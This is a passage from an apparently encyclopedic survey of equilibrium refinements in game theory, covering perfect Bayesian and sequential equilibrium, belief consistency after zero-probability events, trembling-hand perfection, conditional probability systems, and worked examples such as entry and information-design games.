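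Ouyang and colleagues call the last kind of answer a signaling-free belief. It is computed by taking past actions as given, without inferring anything from the fact that a player chose them, so it does not depend on strategies. When Bayes' rule would divide by zero, the common belief can be anything that gives no weight to states the signaling-free belief excludes, because no strategies could have led to those states. In a game tree this limit is automatic, since an information set contains only points that play can reach.

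Inaction can also be informative in continuous time. De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight*, study two players who watch a randomly moving quantity until it hits 0 or 1. Either player can stop the game earlier, and player 1 then pays player 2 an amount that typically rises with the quantity. Each would rather the other stopped first. Player 1 knows from the outset which end the quantity will hit, but player 2 does not. If it will hit 1, player 1 sometimes stops at random when the quantity reaches a new high. Each new high without a stop therefore makes player 2 think 0 more likely, so she stops sooner, as player 1 wants.

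Randomness that arrives continuously does not fit an ordinary game tree with chance moves. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) extends the tree model to cover it and generalises perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

### Beliefs run forward and strategies run backward

A player's current belief depends on the strategies the other players used earlier, so beliefs have to be computed forward in time. Strategies have to be computed backward, because a player's best current strategy depends on what will happen later as well as on the player's beliefs. Beliefs and strategies therefore have to be solved for together.

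In some games, the common belief is the same under every strategy profile, for example when actions reveal nothing that matters later. The signaling-free belief is then the only consistent one, so one can work out all the beliefs first and the strategies afterwards. A lone decision maker can do the same, since she knows her own past actions.

Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, study a harder case in which two opponents control the same system and each observes it only through a private noisy sensor. Neither knows the other's input, so the errors in a player's estimate depend on the opponent's strategy. Their algorithm holds the strategies fixed while computing the estimates forward in time, then holds the estimates fixed while computing the strategies backward in time, and repeats. Because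 the players share no record of play, each would also have to estimate the other's estimate of her own estimate, and so on endlessly. Guan and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that each player takes the other's estimate to equal her own, which they describe as their most restrictive assumption.

Ouyang and colleagues instead work backward and solve each period for every common belief that might arise. In the last period of the channel game, in which losing a packet costs 2 and any successful transmission earns both senders 1, the solution changes when the probability that a sender has a packet passes 2/3:

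- If both probabilities are below 2/3, each sender transmits whenever she has a packet.
- If only one is at or above 2/3, that sender transmits and the other stays silent.
- If both are at or above 2/3, each sender with a packet transmits with probability 2/3 divided by the probability that others give to her having one.

In the period before, the strategy and the updating rule have to be found together, because the strategy must be optimal given how the others will interpret actions, and that interpretation must be correct given the strategy.

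Suppose that in the last period one sender has a packet and the other has one with probability 1/2. If the common belief that the first sender has a packet is just under 2/3, both transmit when they can, and her expected payoff is 0. If it is just above 2/3, only she transmits, and she gets 1. Because a slight change in beliefs can make payoffs jump like this, the usual proof that an equilibrium exists does not apply. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that their model always has an equilibrium in which each player's action depends only on their own current state, any public state and the common beliefs.

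The conjecture is false. Tang and co-authors had already found a counterexample in 2023, and the coin game illustrates the problem. Alice keeps heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3 only if keeping and turning are equally good for her whichever side she sees. This requires Bob to guess tails with probability 1/6 after she keeps the coin and 1/2 after she turns it. Her expected payoff is then 1/2 with heads and 1 with tails, whether she keeps or turns the coin. These strategies form the game's only equilibrium.

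Bob assigns probability 1/3 to heads in both cases. If his guess depended only on that belief, he would guess the same way after both of Alice's actions, and she would want to change hers. His guesses differ because of the bonus for keeping the coin, even though it no longer matters to either of them by the time he guesses. Tang and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for every bonus between 0 and 1/3. As in the earlier coin game, a player's belief about the hidden state can be correct but not enough to determine how he should act. A lone decision maker, by contrast, loses nothing by acting on such a belief alone.

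### What Bayes' rule leaves open

In a variant of the earlier entry game, both firms choose simultaneously after the entrant comes in. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the payoffs are as follows, with the entrant's first.

| Entrant's choice | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | −3, −1 | 1, −2 |
| **Accommodate** | −2, −1 | 3, 1 |

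Suppose the entrant stays out but would accommodate if it entered, while the incumbent would fight. After entry, the entrant's choice comes first in the tree, so the incumbent has one information set with two points. If the incumbent believes there that the entrant has chosen Fight, its plan is optimal, because fighting gives it −1 and accommodating gives it −2. The entrant's plan after entry is also optimal, because it would get −2 from Accommodate and −3 from Fight. Staying out gives it 0, which is better than either. The assessment is therefore sequentially rational. It is also weakly consistent, because entry has probability zero and the incumbent may then hold any belief.

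But the profile is not subgame perfect. In the subgame that starts when the entrant comes in, the entrant does better with Accommodate whatever the incumbent does, and the incumbent's best reply is to accommodate as well. The subgame's only Nash equilibrium therefore gives the entrant 3 and the incumbent 1, and the entrant should come in. So an assessment can meet a condition on beliefs at every information set and still contain the kind of empty threat that subgame perfection removes.

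The extension to a player's own changes of strategy does not help here, because the incumbent cannot bring about entry by changing its strategy. Fighting is optimal for the incumbent only if it assigns probability at least 2/3 to the entrant having chosen Fight, but the entrant's strategy gives that choice probability zero. From entry, the incumbent can infer that the entrant departed from its plan to stay out, but not that it also abandoned its plan to accommodate.

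The result depends on the order in which the modeller draws two simultaneous choices. If the incumbent's choice comes first in the tree, the entrant's choice lies in the future, so the incumbent must expect the entrant to follow its strategy and play Accommodate. Fighting is then no longer optimal. If the entrant's choice comes first, the incumbent's expectation is a belief about a past move, which weak consistency does not restrict here.

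## How does sequential equilibrium choose beliefs after a surprise?

Bayes' rule gives no belief at an information set reached with probability zero. If every player took every action with some positive probability, however small, Bayes' rule would give a belief at every information set. Kreps and Wilson therefore calculate beliefs for nearby strategy profiles in which every action has positive probability, and then let those profiles approach the one they want to test.

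### Beliefs as limits

Testing an assessment (σ, μ) takes three steps:

1. Choose a sequence of strategy profiles σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on that approaches σ. Each profile must give every action positive probability at every information set. Chance moves keep their fixed probabilities.
2. For each profile σₙ, divide the probability of reaching each point by the probability of reaching its information set. The result is a single belief system μₙ, since no information set has probability zero.
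3. Check whether the beliefs μₙ approach μ.

The assessment is fully consistent if at least one sequence passes the check. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is fully consistent and sequentially rational.

The profiles σₙ serve only to determine beliefs. They need not be optimal, because sequential rationality applies only to σ and μ. A player at an unexpected point therefore attributes it to small past mistakes and expects everyone to follow σ from then on. On the equilibrium path, the limit equals the belief that Bayes' rule gives for σ, so full consistency implies weak consistency. The definition needs a finite game, because no strategy can give positive probability to each of a continuum of actions.

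In the two-way entry game, the entrant plans to stay out. Suppose it instead chooses In1 with probability *ke* and In2 with probability *e*, where *k* is a fixed positive number and *e* shrinks towards zero. After entry, the incumbent's probability for In1 is

*m* = *ke* / (*ke* + *e*) = *k* / (*k* + 1).

The belief *m* depends only on the ratio *k* of the probability of In1 to that of In2, because the size of the mistakes cancels. The belief is 1/2 when *k* = 1 and 2/3 when *k* = 2, and setting *k* = *m*/(1 − *m*) produces any *m* strictly between 0 and 1. A belief of 0 or 1 requires one mistake probability to shrink faster than the other. If In1 has probability *e* and In2 has probability *e*², then *m* = 1/(1 + *e*), which approaches 1 as *e* approaches 0.

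Full consistency thus allows every belief in this game. In the version where the incumbent gets 1 from fighting an entrant that used In1, fighting is optimal if *m* is at least 2/3. (Out, Fight) is therefore a sequential equilibrium, supported by any *k* of 2 or more.

*The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) uses this freedom in a market where sellers get high or low news about the quality of their goods. The equilibrium relies on buyers treating any unexpected price as a sign of low quality. To support this belief, the paper assumes that mistakes after high news vanish faster than mistakes after low news. An unexpected price can only come from a mistake, so when buyers see one, the probability they assign to low news approaches 1. Full consistency also allows the opposite assumption, which would make the same price a sign of high quality.

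### What independent mistakes rule out

In the game where both firms choose simultaneously after entry, the entrant plans to stay out, and to accommodate if it does enter. The empty threat survived weak consistency because the incumbent could believe that an entrant had chosen Fight. Suppose the entrant comes in by mistake with probability *e* and then picks Fight by mistake with probability *d*. The incumbent's probability for Fight after entry is

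*ed* / (*ed* + *e*(1 − *d*)) = *d*,

which goes to zero. The incumbent must therefore be certain that the entrant has accommodated, so it accommodates too. The assessment with the empty threat is not fully consistent, whichever of the two simultaneous choices comes first in the tree. Mistakes at different information sets are independent, so coming in by mistake is no evidence of a second mistake.

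Mistakes by different players are also independent, which has less obvious effects. In an example from Milchtaich, four players each choose L or R, and a fifth learns only how many chose L. The strategy profile has all four choosing R, but the fifth player learns that two chose L. His information set has six points, one for each pair who could have chosen L. He assigns probability *p*₁₂ to the pair being players 1 and 2, and so on for the other pairs.

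If player *i* chooses L by mistake with probability *e*ᵢ, the probability that exactly players 1 and 2 do so is *e*₁*e*₂(1 − *e*₃)(1 − *e*₄). Dividing this by the total for all six pairs gives *p*₁₂. In the product *p*₁₂*p*₃₄, each of the four players makes the mistake once and avoids it once. The same is true of the other two ways to split four players into pairs, so

*p*₁₂*p*₃₄ = *p*₁₃*p*₂₄ = *p*₁₄*p*₂₃

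for all such mistakes, and therefore also in the limit.

The fifth player may be certain that players 1 and 2 chose L, which makes all three products zero. He may also think the six pairs equally likely, which makes each product 1/36. But he cannot give probability 1/2 to players 1 and 2 and 1/2 to players 3 and 4, because the first product would be 1/4 and the others zero. Under that belief, learning that player 1 had chosen L would make him sure that player 2 had too. Someone who suspected a secret agreement between one pair or the other might reason this way, but independent mistakes cannot produce the belief, even though it is an even mixture of two beliefs that full consistency allows.

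A single sequence has to generate the beliefs at all information sets, which creates further links between them. If a regulator also sees that a firm has entered but not how, the regulator must give In1 the same probability *m* as the incumbent does, even though any *m* is allowed. Suppose instead that the incumbent has *m* = 1/3 and plans to fight half the time, and that a bank has to make a decision in every case except when an In1 entrant meets a fight. The three remaining cases have weights 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, so the bank's probabilities must be 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (Graf, Engesser and Nebel, 2024) shows that an arbitrary belief can even constrain beliefs in a separate part of the tree. *Bayesian and Consistent Assessments* (Pimienta, 2009) identifies exactly the trees in which the single-sequence requirement adds nothing to Bayes' rule on the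 path and in every subgame.

In 1991, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole questioned why all players, such as the regulator and the incumbent here, should have the same theory of events that nobody expected. *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium* (Luo, Qian and Sun, 2020) quotes the passage. The usual defence is that equilibrium already assumes that players share beliefs about one another's strategies. Fudenberg and Tirole were not sure they found this convincing, and the defence is weaker off the path, where players have no experience that could bring their beliefs together.

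### Existence and trembling-hand perfection

Every finite game with perfect recall has at least one sequential equilibrium, and the equilibrium's strategies are always subgame perfect (Bonanno, *Game Theory*, 2015). A subgame starts at a single point, so the probability of reaching that point is a factor in the probability of everything inside the subgame and cancels out of every belief there. Beliefs inside the subgame therefore follow Bayes' rule wherever the strategies lead from that point, and optimal play under such beliefs is a Nash equilibrium of the subgame.

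Kreps and Wilson derived the existence of sequential equilibrium from Selten's trembling-hand perfection. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2025) restates Selten's definition in terms of beliefs. A strategy profile that gives every action positive probability, together with its Bayesian beliefs, is ε-perfect if, at every information set, any action that does worse than another gets probability at most ε. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero.

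These profiles exist for every ε, since a game in which players must give each action some minimum probability still has an equilibrium. All the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so some sequence of the profiles converges, together with its beliefs, as ε goes to zero. An action that is strictly worse in the limit is also strictly worse late in the sequence, so its probability goes to zero. The limit is therefore sequentially rational and fully consistent, so every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is sequential.

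The converse can fail, because Selten's players have to choose well while mistakes are still possible. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a small game that fits the two-way entry story. With payoffs to suit the two firms, and a number *u* left open, it looks like this:

| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In1** | −1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| **In2** | −2, *u* | 2, 1 |

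Accommodating gives the incumbent 1 however the entrant came in. If *u* is below 1, fighting is always worse, so (Out, Fight) is neither a sequential equilibrium nor trembling-hand perfect. If *u* is above 1, fighting is optimal when *m* is at most (*u* − 1)/(*u* + 1), and both concepts allow the profile. If *u* is exactly 1, fighting is as good as accommodating when the incumbent is certain of In2, and worse otherwise. Full consistency permits that certainty, so (Out, Fight) is a sequential equilibrium. But it is not trembling-hand perfect, because trembles give In1 positive probability and fighting then gives the incumbent 2*m* less than accommodating.

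Cao and Dang capture the difference by letting players tolerate a small loss γ. An action has to become rare only if it is worse than another by more than γ. The limits obtained by letting mistakes vanish first and then shrinking γ to zero are exactly the sequential equilibria. In the example, the loss of 2*m* falls below any fixed γ as *m* goes to zero, so the incumbent may fight.

Kreps and Wilson showed that, for almost all payoffs, almost all sequential equilibria are trembling-hand perfect. Blume and Zame (1994), in *The Algebraic Geometry of Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, proved that for almost all payoffs the two sets of strategy profiles are identical. "Almost all" payoffs means that, for a given tree, the exceptions form a set of lower dimension, like the single value *u* = 1 on a line. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*,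 extended the result to quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for others' future mistakes but not their own. The equivalence may still fail in a particular game with ties, which are common in applied models. In a bargaining model, for example, every rejected offer may leave both sides with nothing.

### Finding equilibria by algebra

In a small game, one can find all the sequential equilibria by hand, case by case. Cao and Dang do this for Selten's horse, where the sequential equilibria are the Nash equilibria in which players 1 and 2 both go Across. In these, player 3 must assign a probability of at most one third to player 1 having gone Down, and such beliefs arise when player 2's mistake is at least twice as likely as player 1's. In another of Selten's games, with only four information sets, the sequential equilibria include one that would be hard to guess, in which player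 1 first randomizes between two actions with probabilities 24/49 and 25/49.

The conditions for sequential equilibrium can be written as equations and inequalities instead of being checked case by case. Those for optimal play are easier to write than those for beliefs. For each action, let *D* be its expected payoff minus the payoff from the player's planned mixture at that information set. Players use only best actions if *D* is at most zero for every action and each action's probability times its *D* equals zero. When beliefs are fully consistent, it is enough to check these conditions at one information set at a time, which is called the one-deviation property.

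Full consistency is harder to write down, because its definition involves a limit. Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny showed in 1997 how to remove it. When every action has positive probability, the ratio of the beliefs at two points equals the ratio of the products of the action probabilities that lead to them. Multiplying out gives an equation without division, which still holds in the limit. In the two-way entry game, it is

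*m* × P(In2) = (1 − *m*) × P(In1).

If the entrant stays out, both sides are zero and *m* is free. In the simultaneous game, the probability of entry cancels. Writing *f* for the incumbent's belief that the entrant has chosen Fight,

*f* × P(Accommodate) = (1 − *f*) × P(Fight).

The entrant's plan makes these probabilities 1 and 0, so *f* must be 0. Combining several ratios can cancel all the action probabilities and leave equations that involve only beliefs, such as *p*₁₂*p*₃₄ = *p*₁₃*p*₂₄.

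Kohlberg and Reny found that finitely many equations of this kind are equivalent to full consistency. Graf and colleagues worked out how to generate them all and added the conditions for optimal play, which gives a single system whose solutions are exactly the game's sequential equilibria. Mathematica then solves the system and returns all the equilibria, even when there are infinitely many. It gives ranges for each probability, which depend on the values chosen for the earlier probabilities. It can also leave some payoffs unspecified and solve a whole family of games at once.

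This method works only for very small games. To generate the equations, the program may have to consider 3^*M* cases, where *M* is the number of actions plus the number of pairs of points that share an information set. In Selten's horse, *M* is 7, so there are 2,187 cases. In Milchtaich's example, *M* is at least 70 if the four players choose without seeing one another's choices, so there are more than 10^33 cases before any shortcuts. The time needed to solve the equations grows even faster, doubly exponentially in the number of unknown probabilities. In 2024 the program could handle the horse and small signalling games, and Graf and colleagues hoped to reach Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards.

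A better program could not remove the difficulty in general. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a survey of hard computational problems, Hansen proved in 2019 that deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium is part of a sequential equilibrium is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

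Numerical methods can handle larger games by looking for only one equilibrium. Cao and Dang start from an artificial game whose single solution is easy to compute, then gradually change it into the real game, tracking the solution as it changes. On games with random payoffs, the faster of their two versions took about 11 minutes on average for two players with 128 information sets between them, and about 37 minutes for seven players with 16 between them.

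Sequential equilibria are much easier to compute in two-player zero-sum games. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) cites a 2017 method that finds a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which is also sequential, in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The 2026 paper gives a polynomial-time method for extensive-form proper equilibrium, a stricter concept that also restricts how likely different mistakes are.

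### Are small mistakes a good foundation?

One complaint is that the theory assumes mistakes without explaining them. Whether the incumbent fights can depend on *k*, but the definition doesn't explain how *k* is determined. Defenders can answer that the mistakes need not be real. On this reading, a sequence of profiles only represents which departures from the plan are more likely than others, with the requirement that separate departures be independent. This makes the definition easier to accept, but *k* is just as arbitrary. Milchtaich objects that modellers in effect choose off-path beliefs much as they choose strategies, but only the strategies have to be justified by payoffs.

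A more specific problem is that full consistency depends only on the tree and the probabilities, not on payoffs. In the last table with *u* = 2, the incumbent fights if it gives In1 a probability of at most one third, and full consistency allows such a belief. Yet the entrant does better with In1 than with In2 whatever the incumbent does. An incumbent that sees unexpected entry and infers In2 is therefore assuming that the entrant both abandoned its plan and chose the worse way to enter. Trembling-hand perfection also allows this belief.

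Some theories assume that worse mistakes are less likely. In Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, a worse mistake can be at most ε times as likely as a better one, and ε goes to zero. In2 then becomes negligible next to In1, *m* goes to 1, the incumbent accommodates and the entrant comes in. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfey's logit model has a similar effect. Players choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(γ × its expected payoff), where γ here measures how precisely they choose. As γ grows without limit, one can trace their play to a sequential equilibrium. In1 is always worth 1 more than In2, so *m* = 1/(1 + exp(−γ)). This is 1/2 when players choose at random and rises towards 1 as γ grows, so it never falls to one third.

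There is still a case for keeping payoffs out of the basic definition, because proper equilibrium and the logit model each assume a particular theory of how people make mistakes, which may be wrong for the situation at hand. Full consistency assumes only independence and a common explanation, and a modeller who knows more about the players' motives can add restrictions.

Finally, limits can be laborious to construct. Watson pointed out that in a complex game one has to specify a sequence that determines beliefs at every information set. Cao and Dang collect this complaint and others. Kreps and Wilson were not satisfied with their own definition, and Osborne and Rubinstein called it a rather opaque technical assumption. Kreps later remarked that a lot of bodies are buried in the definition. For example, *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987)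 corrected the original paper's claim that a single strategy profile can always explain a fully consistent belief.

Kreps and Wilson offered a shortcut that amounts to counting powers of *e*. The shortcut labels each action the players use with 0 and every other action with a positive whole number, higher for less likely mistakes. The labels on the way to each point are then added up, and only the points with the lowest total in their information set get positive probability. If In1 has label 1 and In2 has label 2, the incumbent is certain of In1. When several points tie for the lowest total, the labels don't determine how to divide the probability among them, so the ratios must be found another way.

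For larger games, some researchers give up full consistency. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, call it "unintuitive and hard to verify". Their algorithm uses a weaker condition that ranks the points of the tree by plausibility and does not require taking limits. They prove that the algorithm converges to a sequentially rational solution in two-player zero-sum games. In experiments, it also performed well on medium to large two-player games that are not zero-sum.

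## Can beliefs after a surprise be restricted without assuming small mistakes?

Most applied papers do not use sequential equilibrium. It is laborious to check, is undefined for games with a continuum of actions, and excludes some beliefs that an economist may want to allow. According to Watson, these drawbacks lead practitioners to use perfect Bayesian equilibrium instead. This is also a sequentially rational assessment, but it restricts beliefs directly, without assuming small mistakes, usually by requiring "Bayes' rule where possible".

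### Where is Bayes' rule possible?

A player may have no earlier belief to update, although the phrase suggests that she revises her beliefs freely after a surprise and then goes back to updating.

*Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, by Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), contains a game in which players C and D move only if A or B departs from the plan. C sees who departed and, either way, picks left or right with probability one half. D sees C's pick but not who departed. Suppose D would be sure that A departed if she saw left, and sure that B departed if she saw right. Each belief is legitimate on its own, since it follows an event of probability zero. Together they make no sense, because C's pick doesn't depend on who departed. But no earlier belief rules them out, since D has no earlier turn and C, who does move earlier, knows who departed. Mailath's "almost perfect Bayesian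 equilibrium" applies Bayes' rule from any information set to any later one that the strategies reach from it, and it still allows D's pair of beliefs.

*A Formal Definition of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Extensive Games* also presents games in which the meaning of "whenever possible" is unclear. Battigalli concludes in his 2026 lecture slides that there is "no universally accepted notion" of the concept, although economists use it widely. He traces the confusion to two further assumptions that theorists wanted to add to Bayes' rule, often without stating them. Suppose player 1 privately knows something and makes an unexpected move. Bayes' rule alone lets players 2 and 3 draw different conclusions about what player 1 knows. If player 2 then makes an unexpected move as well, player 3 may change her mind about player 1 again, even though player 2 had no information about what player 1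 knew. Excluding the disagreement requires assuming that players with the same information revise their beliefs in the same way, and excluding player 3's change of mind requires assuming that a player's move is evidence only about what that player knows.

### No signaling what you don't know

In 1991, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole gave a precise definition for one class of games. Chance first gives each player a private type, such as high or low costs, independently of the other players' types. Play then proceeds in stages, and after each stage everyone sees what everyone did. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if they meet these conditions:

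- The belief about a player's type changes from one stage to the next only because of that player's own latest action.
- It changes by Bayes' rule whenever the action had positive probability given the current belief, including after earlier surprises.
- Beliefs about different players' types remain independent of one another.

The first condition is known as "no signaling what you don't know".

Suppose two firms each have low costs with probability 1/2. Firm 1 plans to charge a low price if its costs are low, and to do so half the time if they are high. Firm 2 plans to charge a high price whatever its costs. Both then charge a low price. A third firm's probability that firm 1 has low costs must be (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, as if firm 2 had kept to its plan. The third firm can hold any belief about firm 2's costs, because neither type of firm 2 planned to charge a low price. But if it assigns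 probability 1/5 to low costs, and firm 2 next does something that its low-cost type always does and its high-cost type does half the time, that probability must rise to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3.

These conditions are easy to check, and sequential equilibrium implies them. But many models fall outside the class, for instance because types are correlated, or because one player sees an action that another does not.

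### Probabilities for events of probability zero

For general games, one can give up the idea that conditional probabilities must come from dividing one probability by another. Alfréd Rényi proposed this in 1955, and Roger Myerson brought it into game theory in the 1980s. A conditional probability system assigns a probability distribution to every possible event *B*, including events of probability zero. Given *B*, all the probability lies inside *B*, and the distributions for different events satisfy the chain rule. If *A* is part of *B* and *B* is part of *C*, then

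P(*A* given *C*) = P(*A* given *B*) × P(*B* given *C*).

When *B* has positive probability given *C*, this is Bayes' rule. When *B* has probability zero given *C*, both sides are zero, so the equation doesn't restrict P(*A* given *B*).

The chain rule settles the puzzle about D by requiring her to hold the same belief about who departed whether C picked left or right. Let *q* be the probability she assigns to A having departed, given that somebody did; *q* can take any value from 0 to 1. Given a departure, "A departed and C picked left" has probability *q*/2 under C's strategy, and "C picked left" has probability 1/2, so the probability that A departed given left is *q*. The same calculation gives *q* after right.

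Merotto and Wolitzky propose that perfect Bayesian equilibrium should restrict beliefs in only two ways. All players' beliefs must come from one conditional probability system over the end points of the game, and each player must expect everyone to follow the strategies from any point that the player thinks possible. These beliefs can still be explained by small mistakes, because Myerson proved that every conditional probability system is a limit of ordinary probability distributions in which every outcome has positive probability. Unlike in a sequential equilibrium, the mistakes may be correlated.

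Their motivating example has three firms. Each gets 0 if it does not invest, and the number of firms that invest minus 3/2 if it does. Firms A and B choose simultaneously, and C sees B's choice but not A's. In equilibrium all three invest and get 3/2 each. If C sees that B has not invested, investing is worth 1/2 to C if A has invested and −1/2 if not, so C should invest only if it thinks A invested with probability at least one half. If mistakes are independent, C remains certain that A invested, and so invests. If C's beliefs need only form a conditional probability system, C may suspect that a shock hit both A and B, and not invest. That suspicion seems sensible, and ruling it out needs an argument. But if C blames a shock, it is unclear why C should be confident that the shock will not affect later moves too. Merotto and Wolitzky's definition excludes the belief that it will, and a concept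 that allowed this belief would not even imply subgame perfection.

The investment game has 8 end points, so a full table of its conditional probability system would have 256 × 255 = 65,280 entries. Merotto and Wolitzky show that a rank and a weight for each of the 15 points in the tree can replace this table. The rank is a whole number that measures how surprising it would be to reach the point, and the weight determines how probability is divided among points with the same rank. In an information set, only the points with the lowest rank get any probability. A rank never falls along a path. From any point that its mover thinks possible, an action that the strategies use leaves the rank unchanged and multiplies the weight by its probability, while any other action raises the rank. This resembles Kreps and Wilson's shortcut of labeling actions, but the weights also determine beliefs when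 ranks tie. If "A invested, B did not" and "neither invested" both have rank 1, with weights 1 and *w*, firm C believes that A invested with probability 1/(1 + *w*), and *w* can be any positive number.

### Independence without mistakes

Battigalli's *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria* (1996) restores independence in a different way, by imposing a condition on a conditional probability system over strategy profiles. He calls this condition the independence property. For any division of the players into two groups, information about only one group's strategies must not change any probability about only the other's, even if that information had probability zero. In the investment game, firm C's probability that A invested must be the same whether or not B invested, so it is 1.

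The property also delivers the equations that the previous section derived from independent mistakes. There, a fifth player learned that exactly two of four players had chosen L, and gave probability *p*₁₂ to players 1 and 2, *p*₁₃ to players 1 and 3, and so on. Suppose player 1 chose L and player 4 chose R, so that one of players 2 and 3 must have chosen L. The odds that it was player 2 are *p*₁₂ to *p*₁₃. If player 1 chose R and player 4 chose L, the odds are *p*₂₄ to *p*₃₄. But the choices of players 1 and 4 are no evidence about players 2 and 3. The odds must be equal, so

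*p*₁₂*p*₃₄ = *p*₁₃*p*₂₄.

This time the equation follows without any sequence of mistakes.

Fudenberg and Tirole had also tried to extend their own rule to all games. They called beliefs generally reasonable if, besides fitting a conditional probability system, they leave the relative probability of two points unchanged when a player who cannot tell the points apart takes the same action at both. They claimed this was equivalent to full consistency, but Battigalli showed that it is weaker than full consistency and even than the independence property. Merotto and Wolitzky describe a similar case. Firm B can now stay out, invest a little or invest a lot, and both A and B plan to stay out. Firm C sees what A did and whether B invested, but not how much. General reasonableness allows C to think that B invested a little if A stayed out and a lot if A invested, although B could not see what A did.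 The independence property requires C to divide the probability between "a little" and "a lot" in the same way whatever A did. Battigalli also found that general reasonableness can depend on which of two simultaneous moves comes first in the tree, the same defect that weak consistency had in an earlier section.

The independence property is also slightly weaker than full consistency. Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny found a game in which beliefs have the property but are not the limit of any sequence of independent mistakes. The two conditions coincide in games with observable deviators, where any unexpected information set reveals who departed from the plan. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria and Cross-Pair Independence from Common Actions* (Dilmé, 2026) develops a rule for general games that compares the likelihoods of two pairs of histories after canceling the actions that the pairs share. Applying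 the same cancellation to collections of any size gives full consistency.

Battigalli offers the independence property as a benchmark and does not insist that players should always reason this way. He grants that Kreps and Ramey make "a quite convincing case" for expecting opponents' moves to be correlated in a part of the game that nobody expected to reach. Watson objects that the property is hard to use in practice. It requires specifying a conditional probability system over all strategy profiles and checking the property everywhere, which seems to be about as hard as finding a suitable sequence of mistakes.

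### A test that nobody expected

Watson's own condition came from a gap in applied work, which a small example illustrates. Chance picks state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. Player 1, the sender, does not see the state. She designs a test by choosing the probability of a pass in each state. Player 2 sees the design and the result but not the state, then takes action 0 or action 1. His payoff from action 0 is always 0. His payoff from action 1 is 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender wants him to take action 1 in either state.

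If player 2 thinks state 1 has probability *q*, action 1 is worth *q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 2 to him, so he takes it only if *q* is at least 2/3. The sender should let state 1 always pass and let state 0 pass with some probability *r*. After a pass,

*q* = (1/2) / (1/2 + *r*/2) = 1/(1 + *r*),

which is at least 2/3 as long as *r* is at most 1/2. With *r* = 1/2, player 2 is just willing to take action 1 after a pass, and the sender gets her way with probability 3/4. A fully accurate test would achieve this only half the time.

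The literature on information design, the study of how to choose what others will learn, usually solves such problems this way. But the calculation assumes that player 2 interprets every test correctly, including tests he did not expect, and weak consistency does not require this. In one assessment, the sender chooses the fully accurate test. After any other test, player 2 is sure that the state is 0, and takes action 0, unless the result proves otherwise. Switching to the test with *r* = 1/2 would then give the sender nothing, since both results are possible in state 0. No other test gives her more than one half, so she stays with the accurate one. Both players' strategies are optimal given the beliefs.

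Player 2, oddly, treats the sender's choice of test as evidence about a state that the sender has not seen. Merotto and Wolitzky's definition allows this because it lets a surprise move be correlated with chance. Fudenberg and Tirole's original conditions do not cover the game, because player 2 sees a signal that depends on the state. One could redraw the tree so that chance picks the result first and the state last, which would turn player 2's belief about the state into a prediction. But if there are two senders with separate states and separate receivers, and each sender observes the state that matters to the other pair, no tree can put both states after the receivers' moves.

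Watson's condition, plain consistency, restricts how a player's beliefs change between two of her successive turns. Suppose that at the first turn she regards one part of the strategy profile as independent of the rest, and that what she has learned by the second turn consists of one fact about that part and a separate fact about the rest. If she had given the first fact positive probability, she must update her belief about that part by Bayes' rule, even if she had given the other fact zero probability. The full definition also covers cases where the information separates this way only once one fixes what happened in the rest of the profile.

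Here the part is chance's choice of state and test results, and the rest includes the sender's strategy. Before play, player 2 regards them as independent. Suppose he then sees an unexpected test with *r* = 0.4, and a pass. Given this test, a pass had positive probability, so his probability for state 1 must be 1/1.4 = 5/7. Action 1 then gives him an expected payoff of 1/7, so he takes it. The sender therefore gets action 1 with probability 0.7, compared with only 0.5 under the accurate test, so the odd equilibrium fails. The same argument works for any *r* below 1/2, so in equilibrium the sender must get 3/4, as the literature assumed.

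Watson proves a general version for games in which one player informs others about a move of chance, including games with a continuum of possible tests. After a surprise, the others must attribute what they see to the sender deviating from her strategy, not to chance deviating from its probabilities. Her choice can still reveal what she knows. For example, if she had seen the state before choosing the test, player 2 could be sure after an unexpected test that the state was 0.

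Watson looked at ten articles with such games in five leading economics journals from 2022 and 2023. One used perfect Bayesian equilibrium without formally defining it, and seven did not analyse the complete game. He says that one of his own early articles did not analyse the complete game either.

Plain consistency implies subgame perfection, because players learn nothing about play inside a subgame on the way to it and so must keep their original beliefs about that play. But the condition does not make different players agree after a surprise, and does not even link one player's beliefs on different branches. Suppose an entrant unexpectedly comes in by In1 or In2. The incumbent cannot see which and fights half the time, and a bank sees only whether there was a fight. Plain consistency allows the bank to be sure of In1 after a fight and of In2 otherwise, although the incumbent's random choice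 gives no information about how the entrant came in. Watson lets the modeller decide how widely to impose the condition, so papers that cite it may use different concepts.

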